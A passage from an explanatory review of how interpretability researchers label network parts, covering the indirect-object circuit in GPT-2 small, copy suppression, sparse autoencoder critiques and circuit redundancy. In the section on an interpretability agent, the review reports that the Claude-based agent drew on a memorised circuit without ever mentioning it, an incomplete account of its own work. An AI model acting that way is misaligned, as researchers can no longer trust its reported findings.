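Hernandez and colleagues, who developed MILAN, ran an experiment that meets part of this standard. They trained a ResNet18 on ten classes of photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. On test photographs with a random, usually wrong, class name, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 channels they examined. They ranked these 300 by how much accuracy on ordinary validation photographs fell when each was removed, then deleted them one by one, starting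 with the least important.

Deleting 13 channels raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, to 63.7%. Ranking all 1,024 channels the same way, without using the labels, gave a gain of less than 1 point. The 4.9-point gain is slightly inflated because the misleading pictures were also used to decide when to stop. Making that decision without them gave a gain of 3.1 points.

The labels therefore helped the researchers find channels that were causing mistakes, which shows that response labels can be useful. This doesn't contradict Leavitt and Morcos, whose evidence on image networks is about selectivity for classes, because the text appeared on pictures of every class. The experiment also relied on ablation, which the researchers used to choose 13 of the 300 channels they had shortlisted with MILAN. All 300 may respond to text, but the evidence that channels lower accuracy when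 the text is misleading covers only those 13 as a group.

In another MILAN experiment, Hernandez and colleagues deleted channels from an ImageNet ResNet18 according to the words in the channels' descriptions. Accuracy fell faster when they started with channels whose descriptions were rich in adjectives than when they deleted channels at random. They conclude that channels for attributes are relatively important. But those channels are most common in the early layers, where a deletion affects every later layer, so their position could explain the result equally well. Comparing channels within the same layer would separate the two explanations.

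## Role names for attention heads: the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small usually gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" after the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this preference to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and gave them role labels such as "name mover". Other researchers adopted the labels, and some later tested them on other text.

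Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two scores averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

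A person could do the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), dropping any name that appears twice, and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues proposed that the heads carry out roughly these steps.

### Seven kinds of head

Researchers write a head's layer and number with a dot between them, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

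| Name | Heads | Acts at | Attends mostly to | Adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | the fact that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
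| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | varies |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, while path patching changes it along only one route, such as directly to the classifier head, and holds the other attention heads at their original outputs. They got the replacement output by running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. If the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrinks, the head helps with the task through that route.

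The gap between the two names' scores fell most when Wang and colleagues altered the direct path from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the output. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more weight they gave a name, the more they raised its score. The researchers then simulated each head attending only to a single name. That name was among the five tokens the head raised most in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. The label "name mover" is well supported on these sentences because separate tests cover where the heads attend and what they write.

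Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, and gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. Four earlier heads strongly affected the name movers' queries. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so the researchers named them S-inhibition heads.

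This name is easy to misread. The S-inhibition heads don't lower the score of "John" themselves, and much of what they write isn't about the name "John" at all. Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences and found two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The gap between the right and wrong names was approximately

gap ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

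Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to Mary's position in the sentence. Similarly, t is 1 if the name signal is correct, −1 if it is for "Mary" and 0 if it is for an unrelated name. With only the position wrong, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, so the model should score "John" higher (the measured gap was −0.99). With only the name wrong, it gives 1.32, so the model should still score "Mary" higher (the measured gap was 1.77). The heads mainly affect which position the name movers avoid, whatever name is there.

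The duplicate token and induction heads supply the repeated name's position. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in these heads' outputs, the gap fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

"Induction head" is an older name. In a text of the form "A B … A", such a head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. Here B is "went", and predicting "went" after the second "John" wouldn't help. The heads attend to "went" as usual, but the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". The old name correctly describes their attention but is misleading about their contribution to this task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads.

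### Backup heads

To see whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The gap shrank by only 5%. Heads that had previously done little now raised the score of "Mary", and Wang and colleagues named eight of them backup name movers.

Ablation alone would therefore have suggested that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching, which keeps the other heads' outputs fixed, showed their importance.

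"Backup name mover" describes what these heads do after an ablation, but they behave quite differently from one another before it. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble weak name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favors "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", and Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing negatively. Which heads are on the list also depends partly on their 2% cut-off for effect size, which they call arbitrary.

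They then tested all 26 heads as a circuit by replacing every other head's output with an average. The gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour well and still lack heads that the model would use if other heads failed.

Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results were close when they removed randomly chosen heads or a whole class. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the results differ by up to 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so the names don't explain what the circuit is missing.

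The names also leave out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them together reversed the model's preference, with a gap of −1.1 in favour of "John".

### From negative name mover to copy suppression

The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, which seems an odd thing for training to produce. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads might help the model hedge its predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) looked for a better explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text.

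McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 mostly lowers the score of words the model is about to repeat, which they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct "war" more likely. In the sentence about the store, the word the model is about to repeat is "Mary", so the same mechanism lowers the score of the right answer.

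Part of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token would put it among the ten tokens that the head lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, if the model is predicting a given token, the head's weights favour attending to an earlier copy of it over any other token. The attention result could have arisen simply because the head matches similar tokens, but a control for this gave much weaker matches.

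They also measured how much of the head's behaviour the explanation covers. They built a stripped-down version of the head that could do only copy suppression, and compared it with removing the head altogether:

share explained = 1 − (change with the stripped-down head) / (change with the head removed)

If removing the head moves the model's predictions by 0.100 and using the stripped-down version moves them by 0.023, the explanation accounts for 77% of the head's effect. McDougall and colleagues measured 76.9% on web text, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. This is unusually strong support for a role label because it covers ordinary text as well as one kind of sentence. However, about a quarter of the head's effect remains unexplained, and the researchers can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

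"Negative name mover" was accurate for the original sentences but too narrow, because names are just what the model tends to repeat in those sentences. The label also made the head look harmful, when on web text the head improves the model's predictions overall.

Copy suppression explains some of the model's resistance to ablation too. Without the name movers, 10.7 and 11.10 have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the score of "Mary" less. If their combined contribution to the gap rises from −2.0 to −0.8, and that of the backup heads rises from 0.2 to 2.0, the negative heads account for 1.2 of the total recovery of 3.0, or 40%. McDougall and colleagues measured 39% in GPT-2 small. The backup heads work differently, attending less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are gone.

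Wang and colleagues had suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### Revised labels on random text

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) needed labelled heads for their study of GPT-2 small's weights, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, so they rechecked three of the original classes. They fed the model 128 different sequences, each made of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, and recorded where each head attended. A head's duplicate token score, for example, is its average attention weight on the earlier copy of the current token.

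| Head | Original label | Result on random text | Revised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | Duplicate score 0.70, the highest | Duplicate token |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Duplicate score 0.66 | Duplicate token |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | Duplicate score 0.13 | Duplicate token |
| 0.10 | Duplicate token | Not in the top ten | none |
| 5.8, 5.9 | Induction | Not in the top ten | none |

Wang and colleagues had already noticed the problem with these last three heads and called them "fuzzy". Head 0.10 had failed their test on random tokens. On web text, it mostly attended to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to the earlier copy. "Duplicate name head" might therefore be a better label than the original or no label at all. Some later lists of the circuit's heads drop "fuzzy" from all three labels.

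The revised labels better describe attention on random text, but they don't replace the evidence from the original task. Path patching showed an effect for head 0.10, but nobody has shown that head 0.5 contributes to choosing "Mary".

Yamagiwa and colleagues also labelled any unlabelled head "previous token" or "induction" if it ranked in the top ten for that behaviour. This produced ten previous token heads, and the shared label hides a large difference between them. The first, 4.11, gives the previous token 99% of its attention on average, and the tenth, 3.6, gives it 33%.

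"Interpretability in the Wild" gives each head one label, although some heads qualify for more. Head 10.7, for example, ranks in the top ten for induction by attention score. When the model correctly predicts the next token in repeated text, 10.7 attends to the earlier copy of that token, as an induction head would. But 10.7 lowers the token's score while an induction head raises it, so an attention score alone can't distinguish between them.

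### An agent that explains heads

Much of this work took researchers a long time, which is a clear reason to automate it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it the parts of six published circuits, and asked it to work out what each part does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, apply the logit lens and write new test sentences. After each round of results, it proposed several explanations and chose experiments to decide between them. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each part. Claude then grouped parts with similar explanations.

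Haklay and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, match the agent's explanations to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received one fixed batch of results and ran no experiments of its own. The agent also ran some sensible tests, but these did not count because the comparison covered only final answers.

For head 9.9, one of the name movers, the agent tried other verbs, other word orders and sentences with three people. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action and doesn't respond to companies or other non-human things. This label is more specific than "name mover", and published work on acronyms suggests that it is too specific. When GPT-2 small completes an acronym, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer", head 9.9 copies capital letters.

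The circuits that Haklay and colleagues collected include three from GPT-2 small, and several heads appear in more than one of them under different names:

| Head | Mary and John | Acronyms | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | Letter mover | – |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Letter mover | – |
| 5.8 | Induction | Information bridge | – |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token | Fuzzy previous token | – |
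| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | – | Year identification |
| 8.11 | – | Letter mover | Year identification |

"Name mover" and "letter mover" can both be accurate, since both describe a head that attends to a relevant earlier token and copies it. The words "name" and "letter" mostly refer to what was available to copy in the researchers' sentences. A reader who knew only one of these names would probably guess wrong about what the head does on the other task.

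When the agent disagreed with a published label, the label was sometimes inaccurate. Researchers who studied the Mary and John task in Pythia-160M had called head 2.6 a "previous-token head", but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more than chance, since each text has many other tokens to attend to, so the label describes a real tendency, but not what the head does in most cases.

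A second example comes from LLaMA-7B, on prompts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q … Box F contains the". Researchers had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues ran 500 examples and recorded how often each head attended most to the right object. By their figures, 28 of the 40 heads did so in fewer than half of the examples, and the rates ranged from 2% to 90%. The label may suit the heads' combined effect, but it describes most of the individual heads poorly.

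Memorisation may also explain why the agent agreed with published work. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the main classes with mostly correct head numbers, evidently from its training data. During the analysis it never mentioned that it had memorised the circuit, and it rarely used the published terms in its explanations, so the problem would have been easy to miss.

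GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. Its description contained errors that the heads' names make likely. It wrongly described the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the score of "John", and the negative name mover 10.7 as lowering that score too. On this task, 10.7 mainly lowers the score of "Mary".

To see how far Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones:

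result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Shuffling the experimental results sharply reduced Claude's accuracy once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude did use them. Below that level accuracy changed little, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still recognisable. Claude could also take a shortcut by guessing. It couldn't recall the circuit for the boxes task, but from one example it guessed a method broadly similar to the published one.

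### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes. They used the average change in the predictions over 40 examples as a distance between the two heads.

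They then checked whether heads in the same group are closer to one another than to heads in other groups. Let a be a head's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b its average distance from the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

With a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the score is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

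| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, so they reflect something about how the heads work, but their scores are low. On the first task, the name movers were clearly closer to one another than to other heads, yet the average score was only 0.21, even without the eight backup heads, the class that fits its label least well. The agent's groups were usually worse than the published ones, though its best runs beat them on three tasks.

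The test evaluates only the grouping of heads, so swapping the labels "name mover" and "previous token" between two groups would leave every score unchanged. It can also underrate a good group. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but read their input from different directions in the residual stream, and swapping their weights would then break both. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, which seems right.

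### Labels from weights, and labels from psychology

Researchers who read labels from the weights don't have to choose test sentences. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) introduced one such method, MAPS. It turns a head's weights into a table with a row for every input token and a column for every output token. To score a head for "country to capital", the researcher takes a list of known pairs and counts how often the capital is among the highest entries in the country's row. If this holds for 30 of 40 countries, the score is 0.75.

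Such a score supports the claim that the head would raise "Paris" if it attended to "France". It doesn't establish that the head ever attends to countries, or that later layers use the result. Elhelo and Geva therefore also compared their scores with the heads' outputs on real text and tested the effect on the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues had gone further for their single head by also examining the weights that control its attention.

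Yamagiwa and colleagues used the model's weights to study which heads can communicate. Each head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to the residual stream through 64 of its 768 dimensions. Their measure, the projection kernel, is 64 if one head writes to exactly the dimensions another reads, and about 64²/768 = 5.3 if the overlap is random. It was high between the output of the S-inhibition head 8.10 and the query of the name mover 9.6, as expected from the circuit. But it missed other known links, including those from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads. The measure also can't identify a head's function by itself. It singled out head 4.7 as a hub, but they had to look at the head's attention to learn that it mostly copies information from the current position.

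*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) uses much broader labels, such as "retrieval" and "logical reasoning". The method breaks complex questions into smaller ones, tags each with a cognitive function, and trains a classifier to predict the tag from the heads' outputs. The heads that most help the classifier predict a function are labelled with that function. This supports a response label, since the heads' outputs differ between kinds of question. If retrieval questions tend to contain words like "who" and "when", a head that responds to those words would help the classifier just as much as one that retrieves facts.

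The paper also reports that removing these heads lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks, which is evidence that the model uses them but weaker evidence that their names are right. Wang and colleagues could test "name mover" by checking whether the heads copy names, because copying a name is a definite operation. "Logical reasoning" has no similar test until somebody specifies what a head must compute for the label to be true. McDermott's objection to UNDERSTAND applies here with little change.

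### From one task to other text

A role name is well supported on a single task if changing the head's output affects the result through the route the name implies, and a separate test shows that the head writes what the name describes. Researchers also have to check whether other heads compensate when they remove that head. The three name movers meet these conditions on Wang and colleagues' templates.

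The circuit's 87% score depends on how Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs. They replaced a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that each contained three different names. This removes information about which name appears twice but preserves what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name is likely to come next. The score therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between "Mary" and "John" in a model that is already likely to output a name.

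A head's role name may not apply on other text. The head may attend to something different, as head 9.9 does with acronyms, or a different head may perform the role. Larger models can also divide the task differently. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affect the answer attend to neither name, although McDougall and colleagues found heads there that suppress copying.

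The circuit doesn't fully explain how the model handles a small change to the sentence. Wang and colleagues repeated the correct name by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. The model then preferred "John" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. Adding a third "John" instead brought the figure down to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't responsible. Given how the circuit works, we would expect repeating "Mary" to cause errors. But a procedure that drops every repeated name would have no name left to output, and the model still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time. On these sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", not just the second "John", and Wang and colleagues don't know how the model still gets most of them right.

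## Whether layers, heads and neurons are the right units to label

The labels so far have mostly gone to parts that designers built into the network, such as layers, channels, neurons and attention heads. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these are often the wrong parts to name. In outline, the argument is:

1. To explain a network, researchers have to split it into parts that they can study separately, and a label is most useful on a part with one function.
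2. Neurons, heads and layers often have several functions each, or share one function between them.
3. Networks therefore don't divide naturally along the lines of their architecture.

Most of the evidence concerns step 2. Researchers have found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, in both brains and artificial networks, and attention heads that do the same. A function may also be shared among several units. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* gives the example of a network that has stored the fact "The sky is blue". The weights responsible could be spread over many neurons in several layers, so the label would not fit any single neuron.

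How many functions a part has also depends on who is describing it. For example, head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies both names and letters, which could count as one function or two. Because step 2 includes the word "often", some heads may still have a single function, but the conclusion gives researchers a reason not to assume that a given head does.

### Three features in two neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once. Suppose a layer has two neurons, n₁ and n₂, and has to represent dogs, teapots and bicycles:

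| Picture | n₁ | n₂ | Bicycle score (0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Teapot | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Bicycle | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Dog and teapot | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A later layer can recognise a bicycle by checking whether the score is above 0.9, a dog by checking whether n₁ is above 0.9, and a teapot by checking whether n₂ is. This works for each object alone, but in the last row a dog and a teapot together pass the bicycle test, so the arrangement is only useful if the objects rarely appear together.

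Dogs activate n₁ most strongly, so a researcher who looked at its top pictures would call it a dog detector. But ablating n₁ also lowers the score of a bicycle picture from 1 to 0.64, and the network stops recognising bicycles. The features have clean directions in this layer, but not all of them line up with neurons.

Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, when Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's channels, the rotation mixed the channels without adding features to the layer.

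### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Researchers usually label heads as members of a circuit, which assumes there is only one circuit to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again. The model then had to predict the target word.

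Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the words. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition that mixed all four. They drew three separate sets of prompts for each combination of five models and five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits came from ACDC, an automated method that starts with every connection between the model's heads and MLPs. It patches one connection at a time and deletes it if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 54, the overlap is 54/146, or 37%.

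| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words are also bigger. On these results alone, a researcher might label some connections "for rare words" and others "for common words".

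The last two columns show why those labels would be wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found only in one band's circuit. The additions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band.

The circuits also varied when only the sample of words changed. About 90% of the connections specific to one band appeared in only one of that band's three circuits, but a circuit from one sample was just as accurate on another sample from the same band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that was missing when only those found in all five were used.

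The most likely explanation is that the models have redundant routes. If routes A and B can each do the job, ACDC can delete either one but not both, and a tiny difference between prompts may determine which one remains. Calling any one of the 75 circuits "the copying circuit" would then be misleading, because others would work equally well.

Listing only a circuit's heads describes it less precisely than listing its connections. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping only the connections shared by all conditions gave about 12% accuracy. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same heads and MLPs raised accuracy to about 97%, because this restored many connections that ACDC had deleted.

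### Checking that the tests can find a difference

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms, because a test that never finds specialisation would have produced the same result. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue words. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier copy of a word and answer with whatever followed it. After the other, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

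Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged only the copying rule, and ablating the MLPs there damaged only the memorised rule. The researchers ran their whole procedure on those six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

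This is good evidence that the procedure can detect mechanisms as separate as these, but two mechanisms in a pretrained model might be much less separate. The researchers also repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are". The circuits again differed in structure but transferred well, although those for rare words were no longer consistently bigger.

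The study treats each head as one unit, so it can't rule out that a single head uses different features for rare and common words.

### When a head's label depends on a cut-off

Bayat Makou and colleagues also labelled the heads. They averaged where each head attended from the final position and gave it a label if one number passed a threshold and clearly exceeded the others:

| Label | Average attention on | Threshold |
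|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word just before | 0.20 |
| Sink | The first word of the prompt | 0.30 |
| Induction | The earlier copy of the current word | 0.15 |

Most of the remaining heads were labelled "diffuse". A head that puts 0.18 of its attention on the previous word and almost none on the other two positions gets this label, but halving the thresholds makes it a previous token head. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels, depending on the model and the change.

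With the thresholds fixed, labels agreed across the repeated samples for 77% to 87% of heads. Chance could account for much of this agreement because the labels are unevenly distributed. In Pythia-1.4b, 67% of heads are sinks and 27% are diffuse, so two random labellings in these proportions would agree on about 52% of heads.

The third row has a different problem, because its test fits duplicate token heads rather than induction heads. Switching to the usual definition changed the labels of about 13% of heads. The researchers report both versions, but anyone who copied only the labels into another study would probably misread them.

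### Labelling learned features

If features don't line up with neurons, researchers can try to find the features first and label those instead. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a model's activations x into a longer, mostly zero list z and then rebuilds x from it:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is one learned feature. A common version of training minimises

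(squared error of the rebuilt x) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where λ sets how strongly the autoencoder should prefer few and small entries. In the two-neuron example, it could rebuild the bicycle's (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 of "dog" plus 0.8 of "teapot", a total of 1.4, or as 1 of "bicycle". The smaller total gives the right description.

The description with the lowest total isn't always the true one. The picture with a dog and a teapot has activations (1, 1). Its true description has a total of 2, but 1.25 of "bicycle" plus 0.25 of "dog" gives the same activations with a total of 1.5. An autoencoder that kept the total as low as possible would include a bicycle that isn't in the picture. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warn that sparsity is an imperfect stand-in for interpretability.

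Autoencoders also have practical problems. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

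An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so software writes and scores the labels. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that learned features scored consistently higher than the alternatives tested. Researchers took high scores as a sign that the features were real parts of the model's computation.

### Labels for a transformer that never trained

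Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how informative those scores are. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature. They then gave it texts with some words marked, and it judged from the label alone whether the marked words activated the feature.

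Random and trained models got similar scores, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

The labels on the random models may be correct. A random network turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word, and "responds to this word" is then a true response label. But training didn't produce the feature, and the network does nothing useful with it.

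Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured, in bits, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. A feature that responds to a single word scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. The spread grew in deeper layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. The researchers stress that autoencoders may well capture something real in trained models, and that the usual scores can't show it.

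In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They set part of it to random values, kept that part at or near those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on changing specific facts in the model's output, compared with 0.72.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so a researcher who labelled everything an autoencoder found could still miss most of what a model represents.

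Other replies concern the tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that some standard scores fall as an autoencoder trains. *Position* (2026) recommends comparing trained models with the same models before training, when their weights are still random.

At least one method passes that comparison. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features from small groups of a model's dimensions, without an autoencoder. None of the 175 features it looked for reached the method's cut-off in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and only 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the random models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. Heap's result is therefore a problem for particular scores and tools, not for labelling features in general.

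### Dividing the weights, or the structure

Autoencoders divide a model's activations, not the weights that compute them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights. It represents each table of weights as a sum of simple tables, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In the two-neuron example, such a table could read the bicycle direction (0.6, 0.8), which draws on both neurons, and write the "has wheels" direction.

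Training looks for simple tables, only a few of which are needed for any one input. An adversary tests whether the rest are unnecessary by removing the combination of them that does the most damage. In the toy network from the first section, removing both blocks changes nothing, but removing just one changes the output. A method that only removed them together would classify both as unnecessary, while an adversary would remove just one. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that this adversarial step seemed important for finding the parts that really affect the output.

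The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the attention layers, most of the simple tables spanned several heads. One pair, for instance, detects "it" together with some forms of verbs like "is". Attention to the previous token is also spread over several heads, so the label "previous token head" would cover only part of the mechanism in this model. The researchers could also change how the model predicts emotions by editing the weights by hand, which is decent evidence that the tables do what their labels suggest. But the model is tiny by current standards, and the method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input.

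In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) object to plain lists of features, whatever the units are. If a model represented a sentence by adding up its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. They propose that models combine each item with a role, such as subject or object. Suppose "cats" is 2, "dogs" is 5, and the roles are the first and second place in a list. Ignoring the verb, the sentences become (2, 5) and (5, 2), whereas addition gives 7 for both.

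McCoy and colleagues replaced the internal representations of several language models with ones built from an equation of this kind, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the lawyer, and the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Feature labels can therefore all be correct and still leave out who did what to whom.

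### The defence of neurons and heads

Neurons and heads are already parts of the model, so researchers don't have to train anything to find them. They can also remove one exactly, without the reconstruction errors of an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can also be small, which many researchers had doubted.

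They used Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The parents", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". They kept a small set of neurons, replaced the others with their averages, and measured how much of the gap between the two scores survived:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with everything averaged) / (full gap − gap with everything averaged)

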